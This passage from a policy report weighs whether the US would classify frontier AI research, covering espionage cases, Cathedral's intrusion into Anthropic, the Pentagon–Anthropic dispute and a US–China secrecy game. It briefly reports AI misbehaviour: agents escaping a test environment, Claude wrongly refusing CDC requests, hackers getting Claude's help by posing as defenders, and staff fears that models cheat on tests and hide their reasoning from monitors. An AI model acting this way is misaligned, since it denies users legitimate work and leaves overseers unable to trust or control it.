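Allies would have the same problem. When the export order led Anthropic to withdraw its two models in June, businesses and governments in friendly countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that countries without their own developers now have to plan for losing it. Anthropic likewise says it keeps releasing models because the abilities hackers misuse are also crucial for defence. It has a financial interest in those releases, but its investigators did use Claude to analyse the 2025 campaign.

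Officials seem to accept much of this. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, predicted that advanced hacking abilities would be broadly available within the year even though companies were restricting them, according to CyberScoop. In September, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said that the United States and its allies were "buying time for our systems to become more secure," CyberScoop reported. On that reasoning, a restriction helps only while defenders are using the delay to secure their systems, so they need early access to the restricted model.

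Wide access also lets in impostors, such as the hackers who got Claude's help in 2025 by posing as defenders. Governments and companies have therefore compromised by giving a model to selected partners first and to the public later. This hardly resembles classification, because Anthropic's partners needed the company's approval, not a security clearance.

Still, the defenders' argument gives officials little reason not to classify training methods. A hospital needs a capable model but can use it without knowing how it was trained, so officials could classify the method, keep the model on sale and give defenders nearly everything they asked for.

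The argument for giving defenders wider access is also weaker outside computing. OpenAI restricted GPT-Rosalind, a model for the life sciences, in April because of concerns about biological weapons. A software company can often repair a flaw within days of learning about it, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and longer to distribute. After an attack with an engineered pathogen, giving more people a model that could design pathogens would look like a poor defense.

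### When a shock would lead to classification

Secrecy was not the right response to most of the shocks of 2025 and 2026. The attackers had used products on public sale or tools that anyone could download, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a badly isolated test. Classification would look like the right response only if the danger came from knowledge still limited to a few people in American companies. Officials would also have to believe that other countries were unlikely to discover it soon, because otherwise they would be disrupting an industry to gain a few weeks.

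Whether a warning could help anyone would also matter. Publicity about Mythos led companies to repair their software. If no repair existed, telling the public would mostly help attackers, and the defenders' case for openness would be much weaker.

Companies' behaviour would also affect the choice. Officials have had little need for a secrecy law because developers have restricted models on request and reported their own discoveries. That would change if a developer announced it would publish a dangerous method after being asked not to. Congress would probably also want a clear example of terrible harm before passing such a law, and no incident so far is known to have killed anyone.

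The encryption discoveries came closest to meeting these conditions. The companies said the weaknesses did not affect the new quantum-resistant standards, so the NSA could tell everyone to switch, and Anthropic and OpenAI planned to move their own systems by mid-2027. If the new standards had shared the weaknesses, defenders would have had nothing safe to switch to. A public warning would then have helped rivals find the weaknesses without helping defenders, and the NSA would have had a much stronger reason to ask Congress for the power to make the mathematics secret.

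## Whether foreign spying on AI companies would lead to classification

Officials usually learn of an attack from the damage it does, but a competent theft of AI secrets may do no visible damage for months. They therefore have to judge the danger from a few court cases, tests of companies' security, and warnings from people who can't publish their evidence. By December 2026, one court had confirmed a large theft of AI secrets, but the judge found that prosecutors hadn't proved any link to a foreign government.

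### The theft from Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen and US permanent resident, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described the chips and network cards in Google's AI data centres and the software that makes thousands of chips work together to train a model. The charges did not concern any model's weights.

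While he was copying these files, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up, and then started setting up his own, Zhisuan. In November 2023 he circulated a Zhisuan document that mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reports that while Ding was in China, he had an intern swipe his Google badge to make it look as if he was at the office.

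In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires proof that the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the seven espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved this, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Ding had applied to a Chinese government talent programme, but only in late 2023, months after the copying. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* notes. Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) reports that Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year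 minus a day.

The case is good evidence that a single employee could copy a great deal of confidential material over roughly a year, but weak evidence of spying by the Chinese state. As The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out, a Chinese company is not the Chinese government. Classification would very probably have kept Ding away from the material, since he wasn't a citizen. A rule that stopped staff from uploading confidential files to personal accounts would very probably also have prevented the copying, and would have been far less burdensome.

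### The recordings at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI discovered an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room. The FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined the company in July 2025. He has pleaded not guilty to intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison.

Prosecutors have described extensive foreign contacts, though the charge does not allege spying. A member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly urged Alfozan to join an AI initiative in the kingdom, and he agreed but wanted to wait until his OpenAI shares vested, according to CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*. When he was arrested, he had a one-way ticket to Riyadh for a flight three days later. Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*,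 which draws on the *Financial Times*, reports that prosecutors found more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one of a meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. Prosecutors also say he was in touch with the Saudi communications minister.

His lawyers say he has no covert ties to the Saudi government, according to Tom's Hardware's *Saudi OpenAI eavesdropper who bugged company office had hundreds of private recordings* (2026). They describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. In November prosecutors conceded that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government, but they later said his computer held trade-secret material. A judge released him on bail on 24 November, saying there was "no spy story" at that point, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected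 of bugging OpenAI HQ*. OpenAI said it had no sign that he had taken weights, source code or customer data, according to AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room*.

The case may still affect policy. Jay Clayton, who runs both the intelligence agencies and the Super Intelligence Force, implied in October that it mattered for national security. The trial is due to start on 20 January 2027, although the defence wants a delay, and the Force's report is due in February, so evidence of a Saudi operation could come out while Clayton is deciding what to recommend. Such evidence would also complicate a policy designed around China, because Saudi Arabia is an American partner. Its state-backed AI company plans to build a data centre with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, according to The Straits Times' *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case*.

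### Cathedral's test of Anthropic

In early October 2026, a security start-up called Cathedral told Anthropic that it had broken into the company's internal systems. Cathedral's founders are former members of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office. Cathedral's researchers tried for several days to break in directly and failed. They then used AI agents, which in less than 12 hours found a way in through business software that Anthropic buys from other companies.

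The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. According to Inc. Russia, which summarises a *Washington Post* article, Cathedral reached meeting transcripts, salary data and internal messages in which staff discussed advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the intruders had entered a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said they had not reached weights, source code or customers' conversations. It said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of breaking the rules of its testing programme by not disclosing everything it had done. Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with industry practice.

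Cathedral and Anthropic both had an interest in how the story was told, because Cathedral sells security services to three federal agencies and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, read the findings and considered them serious. So did a senior administration official, who told reporters that if "a bunch of kids" could do this, "potentially the Chinese aren't far behind", according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*.

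The test is solid evidence of a weakness, but there was no sign that anyone else had exploited it. The weights were safe, which is only partly reassuring because a short message between two researchers can reveal a training method. A classified project would have kept such messages off internet-connected software. Anthropic could do the same now if it accepted the inconvenience.

### The claim that China is inside every lab

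Harris and Harris go much further, saying that all the leading American labs are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside them. A former defence official with long experience in counter-intelligence told them much the same. A former senior intelligence official said that China had obtained unpublished Google research and made it widely available to university students. In an earlier investigation, insiders at the labs told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights. A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that together would have let someone reach the company's most valuable weights and remove them undetected. He said managers knew about the flaws and left them unfixed for months.

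Almost all of these people are anonymous, and no outsider can check what they said. They may still be right, since people who know about real espionage can rarely publish the proof. But some of the evidence concerns only what a spy could have done. Harris and Harris recommend assuming that China already knows all of the American labs' algorithmic secrets, because stealing them is clearly not hard. That assumption is sensible when designing a security system, but it doesn't establish that the thefts took place.

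Some later events cast some doubt on the claim. The companies that Harris and Harris think probably received stolen secrets include Alibaba and DeepSeek. American developers have since accused both, or people linked to them, of distilling Claude through huge numbers of fraudulent requests. A company that had the latest Claude's weights would have little need to send it 151 million requests. Perhaps Chinese intelligence stole weights and didn't share them, or perhaps the labs' security improved after the report came out in April 2025. The accusations are also weak evidence about whether methods were stolen, because a company might steal a training method and still want Claude's answers as data. It seems likely that Chinese spies have learned some American methods, but much less likely that they routinely have the newest weights.

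### What classification would add

Counter-intelligence means finding and stopping foreign spies. A classified project would combine several kinds of counter-intelligence, most of which companies can already have in some form.

| Measure | What it does against spies | Can a company have it without classification? |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting | Finds people a foreign service could recruit or threaten | Partly: it can check backgrounds, but not search government files |
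| Separated knowledge | Limits what one spy can learn | Yes |
| Criminal penalties | Deters staff from passing on secrets | Partly: trade-secret law applies |
| Counter-intelligence support | Warns of particular spies and disrupts their work | Mostly, if agencies choose to help |
| Isolated computers | Blocks intruders who come in over the internet | Yes, but research gets slower |

Vetting matters because foreign intelligence services recruit people by pressuring their families as well as by offering money. Intelligence professionals told Harris and Harris that China may first limit the careers or medical care of an employee's relatives, and may later imprison them. Investigators therefore ask where a person's family lives and check travel histories. For work on something as dangerous as a nuclear weapon, they might also monitor staff continuously and inspect their phones. A company could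 require all this of its employees, but many engineers would leave, and those it dismissed might sue. Harris and Harris want an executive order that would let labs hire and fire based on such checks. They warn that the official clearance process can miss a criminal record if the person has moved across the country.

Classification makes the clearest difference to criminal penalties. To get a heavy sentence for economic espionage, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant intended to benefit a foreign state, and in Ding's case they couldn't. A law that made AI research secret could punish unauthorised disclosure severely, whoever received the information. Congress could also impose severe punishments without classification, by raising the penalties for stealing AI trade secrets or creating a new offence covering model weights.

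The White House has already committed to sharing intelligence with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to help them counter spying, according to The Next Web. Harris and Harris want the NSA to work directly on every lab's defences. Agencies can show their most sensitive evidence only to people with clearances, so each company would need a few cleared security staff, but its research could stay unclassified.

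### Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project operated under strict legal secrecy, but Soviet spies still took about 10,000 pages of technical material from it. Two of them separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, which gave Soviet leaders confidence that it was not an American trick. The Soviet Union copied that design for its first nuclear test in August 1949.

Money did little to motivate the Soviet Union's spies in the Manhattan Project. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist, had been a Communist activist before he fled the Nazis. Ted Hall was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York in 1944 and offered to spy. The project needed the best physicists it could find in the middle of a war, and many of them sympathised with the Soviet Union, so its managers could not be very selective. AI companies face a similar choice between recruiting the best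 researchers and screening them strictly, since well over half the researchers at one leading lab come from abroad.

Alex Wellerstein argues that the Manhattan Project's security officers were trying to keep it secret from Germany and Japan, the Soviet Union, and Congress and the public at the same time. They mostly succeeded, except with the Soviet Union. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, worried that Congress would cut off the money if it learned how much he was spending. The FBI and army intelligence shared the job of catching spies and disliked each other.

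Secrecy can leak and still be useful. Germany never got the design, and the Soviet Union would presumably have learned more, and sooner, if American physicists had published everything. Secrecy is probably strongest when few people know the secret. Soviet spies made up less than 0.1 percent of the project's employees. Suppose one person in every thousand is a spy, and spies are spread evenly through the staff. If *n* people know a secret, the chance that at least one of them is a spy is 1 − 0.999^n. The second column of figures assumes that better vetting halves the share of spies.

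| People who know the secret | One spy per 1,000 people | One spy per 2,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5% | 2% |
| 600 | 45% | 26% |
| 5,000 | 99% | 92% |

If thousands of people know a secret, vetting them barely helps protect it. A company can protect it much better by telling fewer people, which doesn't require a clearance system. A small group's real odds of keeping it would be worse than these, because a disproportionate number of the atomic spies were senior people.

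In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the historian David Holloway estimated that spying saved the Soviet bomb programme two to three years. Michael Gordin is less sure. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), he points out that Soviet scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously that they may have saved no time, although the data certainly reduced their uncertainty. Holloway's figure is an informed guess but plausible, since checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. Any time saved may have mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, apparently in part because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the United States.

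A country could not save that much time by stealing AI secrets today. If it is eight months behind a rival, it can gain roughly eight months by stealing everything the rival has, or somewhat more if the rival has better unreleased models. The Soviet Union had more to gain because it tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. However, a country that keeps stealing can stay level with its rival.

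The bomb design was easy to steal partly because it was compact, and a new training method may be compact too. A good researcher's sense of which experiments are worth trying is harder to steal because nobody has written it down. Stolen ideas are also less useful if progress comes mainly from building larger data centres.

The stolen design also undermined another American policy. The United States and Britain had tried to slow other countries by buying up the world's high-grade uranium ore. The Soviet Union had only poor ore. Extracting the uranium for a simpler bomb from it was slow and expensive, but the ore was good enough for making plutonium, so spying on the plutonium route helped the Soviet Union get around the shortage. American controls on chip sales to China have the same weakness, because a stolen method that halves the computing needed to train a model has the same effect as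 doubling the supply of chips. This is one of the better arguments for guarding algorithmic secrets, and it applies even if China already knows most of them.

### After a theft

If the FBI announced that Chinese spies had stolen the weights of an unreleased American model, few events would do more to persuade Congress that companies can't keep secrets. But classifying the model then wouldn't keep it from China, and the spies might have taken much else too. Waiting for proof could therefore leave officials with little to protect, but to act sooner they would have to disrupt an industry over a theft they can't prove.

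Harris and Harris answer that past leaks are a bad reason to keep leaking. This is largely right for AI because models become outdated quickly. A bomb design from 1945 was still dangerous decades later, whereas a stolen model falls behind within a year unless the thief can improve it. The United States could also get more out of the same weights by running them on more chips. Secrecy can therefore still be useful after a theft, but only if it protects the next model better than the company protected the last one.

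Whether foreign spying would lead to classification depends on how the theft happened. If hackers came through a supplier's software, a law requiring isolated computers would deal with the problem. If a rival distilled the model, classifying the research would not have helped. Classification would be a natural response if a foreign service had recruited an engineer to pass on an important method, especially if the company had already accepted all the help the government could offer. None of the known cases fits this description.

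Officials would also have to argue that the state guards secrets better than companies do. That argument was awkward in December 2026, just after suspected Chinese hackers got into sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI.

The public might never see the evidence of a theft. American and British investigators identified Fuchs from decrypted Soviet cables, and he confessed. The same cables exposed Hall, but he did not confess, and the US government did not prosecute him because it would not reveal in court that it could read Soviet messages. An agency that learned of an AI theft by spying on China might likewise refuse to make its evidence public. Congress could then be asked to pass a secrecy law based on a briefing that only a few members had heard.

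The most convincing proof of theft would be an American company's weights inside a rival's model. If the rival had released its weights, engineers could compare the two sets directly. Models that different teams train from scratch don't end up with matching weights, and further training would be unlikely to erase every trace of a copy. If the rival kept its weights private, investigators would have to rely on the model's behavior, which is much weaker evidence because a model distilled from the original also imitates its answers and sometimes its mistakes.

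The theft of a method is even harder to prove. Two teams can easily arrive at the same idea independently, so investigators would need something like copied code, an internal document or a confession. They would also need to show that the theft significantly improved the rival's model. If Chinese developers made most of their progress through distillation and their own research, stopping all espionage would hardly change the gap between them and American developers.

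## Whether lost staff and lost trust would push governments to take control

The people who know most about frontier AI work for private companies. They can resign, move abroad or refuse to work for the military, and a government that worries about this may see security clearances as a way to restrict them. It may also stop trusting the companies that employ them. Either worry could make officials want more control, but they could control a company in many ways without making its research secret.

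### Engineers who leave or refuse

A security clearance doesn't stop an engineer from resigning. An engineer who then joins a foreign laboratory could still go to prison for revealing American secrets, but would keep the judgement built up over years of experiments. China limits some of its AI researchers' travel, but a democracy would find that hard to do in peacetime.

Clearances do even less about employees who refuse to do the work. In early 2026, 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", according to Slashdot. They urged their bosses not to let the military use their models for mass surveillance of Americans or for killing without human oversight. According to the docket in Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, employees of both companies also filed a brief supporting their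 competitor Anthropic in its lawsuit against the Pentagon. The letter's signers were a tiny part of Google's workforce, though a few may be hard to replace.

Someone who objects to autonomous weapons can decline to apply for a clearance, so a classified project would have fewer objectors but also fewer engineers to choose from. Secrecy would also reduce protest because people can't object to uses of their work that they don't know about. Some officials might privately like that, but they would find it hard to give it publicly as a reason for classification.

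### What clearances would do to the workforce

Well over half the researchers at one leading American lab come from abroad. Some have become US citizens and could apply for a clearance, but permanent residents and people on work visas almost never can.

Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, 600 of them born abroad, and a third of those 600 have become citizens. The lab then has 600 citizens in total and 400 people who can't be cleared. If a tenth of the citizens refuse to be vetted and another tenth fail or give up waiting, the lab has 480 researchers for classified work and has lost just over half its staff. These proportions are guesses, apart from the share born abroad, but the loss would be large with any plausible numbers. If officials classified only one method, the company could staff that project from the 480 and keep everyone else on ordinary work.

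The process is also slow. A company needs a facility clearance before it can support classified projects, and Anthropic's took 18 months of vetting, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). CAISI estimated that Chinese models trailed American ones by eight months, less than half that time. Companies that already hold a facility clearance could move faster, but the government would still need to vet most of their researchers individually.

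A government could make exceptions for particular foreigners it badly wanted. The Manhattan Project depended on refugees such as Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. But it also let in Klaus Fuchs, who spied for the Soviet Union. After a spying scandal, officials would probably grant fewer exceptions when the project most needed them.

The nearest real test was the export order of 12 June 2026, which barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from accessing the company's two newest models. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Two weeks later it exempted those employees from the rule for Mythos 5, apparently because officials had decided that barring them wasn't worth the trouble.

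Two weeks is too short to show whether engineers would leave for good. The order was also milder than classification, because it concerned access to two models and did not prohibit foreign staff from knowing how Anthropic had built them. Those staff could expect the dispute to end soon, whereas a classification order might shut them out of their field for years.

Many of those people would look for work elsewhere and take what they had learned before the order with them. The government could forbid them to share it but would struggle to enforce that in Paris or Beijing. Classification could therefore speed up the spread of existing methods while slowing the spread of new ones. That may still be worthwhile if the new methods are far more dangerous, but classifying AI research in order to keep talent would not work.

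The order made the next such restriction easier, because Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality, presumably so that it could sort users on that basis if it had to.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The most serious breakdown of trust so far between a government and an AI developer did not involve leaks. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had used a version called Claude Gov since March 2025. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive hacking, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

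In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for a new contract that would let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but not those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without supervision, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every contract for AI services include the "any lawful use" term.

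Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide its services without the restrictions.

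These threats contradict each other, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to buy and the second that it is too important to do without. They make more sense as ways to pressure Anthropic. A senior official had already told Axios (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026) that disentangling the military from the company would be very painful, and that the Pentagon would make Anthropic "pay a price".

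Amodei refused in public on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company did not help during the phase-out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade anyone who did business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had written the department's case against Anthropic, emailed Amodei about the contract and said "I think we are very close here".

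### Two courts, two statutes

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing it for criticising them, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The statute before her defines a supply-chain risk as a danger that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that definition. The government had by then conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable AI models, and relied instead on its lack of trust in the company.

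In April the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the second designation during a war, and on 25 September it upheld that designation by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law behind this designation covers manipulation of a product by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts as manipulation, whatever the motive. He and Judge Neomi Rao said they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, did not think Congress had meant to let the government blacklist a contractor for openly enforcing its own restrictions, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply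 chain risk* (2026).

The evidence that Claude might fail in combat was thin. Anthropic cannot see, change or switch off a copy of Claude once it is running on military systems, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could. The appeals court relied partly on past refusals. In one case, the ordinary commercial model declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic fixed the problem. Still, a supplier that trains a model can shape what the next version will refuse to do, and a military planner could reasonably worry about that without thinking Anthropic was hostile.

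On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials, who had served under both parties, supported the request, arguing that the Pentagon had announced its conclusion first and found reasons later (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). On 18 November the government opposed the request, saying the case raised no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018.

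Even a complete victory for Anthropic would not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. Judge Lin accepted that the department is free to choose its suppliers. The lawsuits are about how far the department can go in stopping other companies from dealing with a company it dislikes.

### Eight other suppliers

When the dispute began, the Pentagon had few alternatives to Anthropic. Until shortly before the designation, Anthropic provided the only AI system that could run in the department's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). The military still used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed.

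In May the Pentagon signed agreements with eight AI companies to put their systems on classified networks. The June memorandum on AI and national security directed agencies to bring in models from several vendors quickly, and the White House blamed the Biden administration for "dangerous single-vendor dependencies". By 20 November Michael had told CNBC that the department did not use Claude for war or for the other tasks Anthropic refused to allow. He still considered the company a supply-chain risk, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

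The US government lost trust in a developer and openly considered forcing it to work, but bought from the developer's competitors instead. Officials threatened to use the Defense Production Act when the Pentagon depended heavily on one company, and they never carried out the threat. This suggests that competition among developers protects them from a takeover. If only one company had a capability that the military thought it needed, officials would have a much stronger reason to take control of that company.

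The government's treatment of Mythos supports this. In April, while Pentagon lawyers were defending the designation, White House officials and Amodei were discussing how to work together on the model, and the NSA was starting to use it. Officials who wanted something only Anthropic had were willing to cooperate with a company they had publicly called a danger.

The dispute also shows that clearing a company to handle secrets doesn't give the government control over how its product is used. Anthropic got its facility clearance while its two restrictions were in force, and nobody accused it of revealing secrets. Hegseth wanted a supplier that would not restrict how the military used its product, and classifying Claude's training methods would not have given him that. Even the Defense Production Act, as he proposed to use it, would have given the military an unrestricted Claude but left the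 company's research unclassified.

### Doubts among the companies' own staff

The Center for AI Safety's September 2026 newsletter reported that the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic that month, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when it needed to.

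More than two dozen sources told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, that AI's power was growing dangerously faster than people's ability to control it. This is broader evidence of concern than two resignations, which could reflect personal grievances. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises two of the staff's main worries: that training that rewards a model for passing tests can teach it to cheat and get around its restrictions, and that the most advanced internal models increasingly hide their real reasoning behind explanations meant to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some employees thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. The sources are anonymous and chose to talk to a reporter, so they may be more worried than their colleagues.

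Staff at both companies were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Lost sales are the strongest practical argument against classification, so classifying a model costs a company much less if it never intended to sell that model. Such a model could also be very useful to a state. One unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and the NSA employs many mathematicians. A government might find it fairly easy to classify a model like that, even if it left every model on the market alone.

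However, a model the staff can't control would be no safer in a classified building. Anthropic's spokesperson made a similar point to Axios, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". Some employees fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety. Classification might reduce that danger by taking a model off the market, but outsiders would also be less likely to hear of a problem in time, because an employee who gave the same interview about a classified model could be prosecuted.

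Some politicians drew the opposite lesson from the report. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wrote that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act. These reactions, reported in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too*, came from Democrats while a Republican held the White House. A party out of power has an interest in public hearings, so its leaders might be less keen on openness if they ran the agencies.

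### Public opinion

In October 2026 a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that most American adults think AI is developing too fast. That gives politicians a reason to restrain the companies but little guidance on how. A voter who wants AI to slow down might be satisfied by a licensing law, a pause or a government takeover. Many would presumably also want to know what the companies were doing, but under classification they would have to trust officials without being able to check.

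Many voters now also have money at stake. Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. An order that stopped the company from selling its main products would cost pension funds and small investors money, as well as the founders. That would not stop a government in an emergency, but it makes classification a less attractive response to ordinary public discontent.

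### What officials do when they lose trust

The remedy officials choose depends on why they lost trust in a company. If they think it will refuse to do what the military wants, they can buy from someone else, as the Pentagon did. If they think it will release something unsafe, they can require tests and licences through a published law. Classification is a natural remedy only if they think the company can't keep a dangerous secret and that no security rule short of classification would make it do so. None of the quarrels and resignations of 2026 was mainly about whether a company could keep dangerous secrets.

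Distrust can still lead to classification indirectly. Officials who take over a company for disobeying them might run it through the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, which routinely classify sensitive work. The military would also have good reasons to hide how a model chooses targets, whatever the reason for the takeover. This route seems more likely than a deliberate decision to classify AI research because of a contract dispute.

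The September ruling makes a takeover somewhat less likely because it gives officials an easier option, letting them exclude a supplier they distrust without proving bad intentions. But the former officials warned that companies might respond by dropping their safeguards. "No company can make good on this commitment" to safe development, they wrote, if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get it blacklisted. If they are right, suppliers will become more obedient but less cautious, which could make a serious accident, and therefore a harsher government response, more likely later.

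### A state that depends on people it distrusts

A common argument against the likelihood of a takeover is that governments can't run frontier AI by themselves. A state that nationalises a laboratory gets the computers and the weights, but the laboratory's best researchers can resign the same day. The White House seems to recognise that it is short of expertise. The June memorandum created an "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of leading experts from outside government and offered partnerships to "willing" companies.

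The reply is strong against a hostile takeover meant to build better models. Researchers who thought the government had bullied their employer would be reluctant to help, and competitors at home and abroad would gladly hire them. Officials who understand this will bargain, as they did over Mythos, and a company can use the negotiations to keep its research unclassified.

The risk of losing staff is a weaker deterrent if the government mainly wants to use a model that already exists. A deployed copy of Claude works without anyone from Anthropic, which is why the military could keep using it after the talks failed. A seized model would fall behind its competitors within a year or so, but that might not matter to officials facing an immediate war.

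Dependence on experts did not keep scientists in charge of the atomic bomb. Phillip Torrone, who manages the electronics company Adafruit, compares Anthropic's position with that of the Manhattan Project scientists who tried to set conditions on the bomb's use and came under pressure to back down. Most of those scientists had already done the work the government needed. AI companies keep more influence than the scientists had as long as their next model matters more than the one they have already built.

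That influence may shrink as AI does more of the research. METR concluded that AI was probably a large part of why Anthropic's progress had sped up. If models eventually do most of what researchers now do, a government could lose nearly all of a company's foreign engineers, and everyone who objected, and still make progress with a few hundred cleared staff. But classification would then leave very few people able to notice that something was wrong with the models, and some of the people who build these models already doubt they can control them.

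## How China and other states bear on the decision

A government can't classify what another country publishes, so centrifuge secrecy depended on West Germany and the Netherlands, both American allies, classifying their research too. With AI, the country most likely to publish is China, whose companies give away the weights of their strongest models. China could also stop publishing, and American officials might then feel they had to do the same.

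### The choice facing two states

Suppose the United States and China each decide whether to classify frontier AI research or leave it open, so that companies may publish or sell what they like. The numbers here are invented for illustration. If both stay open, each gets 10 points. A country that classifies loses 4 points because it sells less and its research slows. It gains only 1 point if its rival stays open, because the rival soon publishes much the same work.

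If the rival has made its research secret, a country that stays open gets only 4 points, since it gives away its findings and learns little in return. Classifying still loses the country 4 points but now gains it 6, because nobody else is publishing what it hides.

| | China open | China classified |
|---|---|---|
| **US open** | US 10, China 10 | US 4, China 7 |
| **US classified** | US 7, China 4 | US 6, China 6 |

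As in Katzke and Futerman's game about racing, each country does best by matching the other, and both do better if both stay open than if both classify. If American officials think China will stay open with probability *p*, staying open is worth 4 + 6*p* to them on average and classifying is worth 6 + *p*, so staying open is the better choice when *p* is above 40 percent.

The best choice depends on the numbers. If classifying lost a country more than 6 points, it should stay open whatever its rival did. If classifying gained it more than 4 points even against an open rival, it should always classify. That could be true of a country with a long lead, because its rival would not publish the same work for years, but the American lead is a matter of months. A country that is behind has less to hide and more to gain from attracting users, which may be why Chinese companies release the kind of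 weights that American companies keep private.

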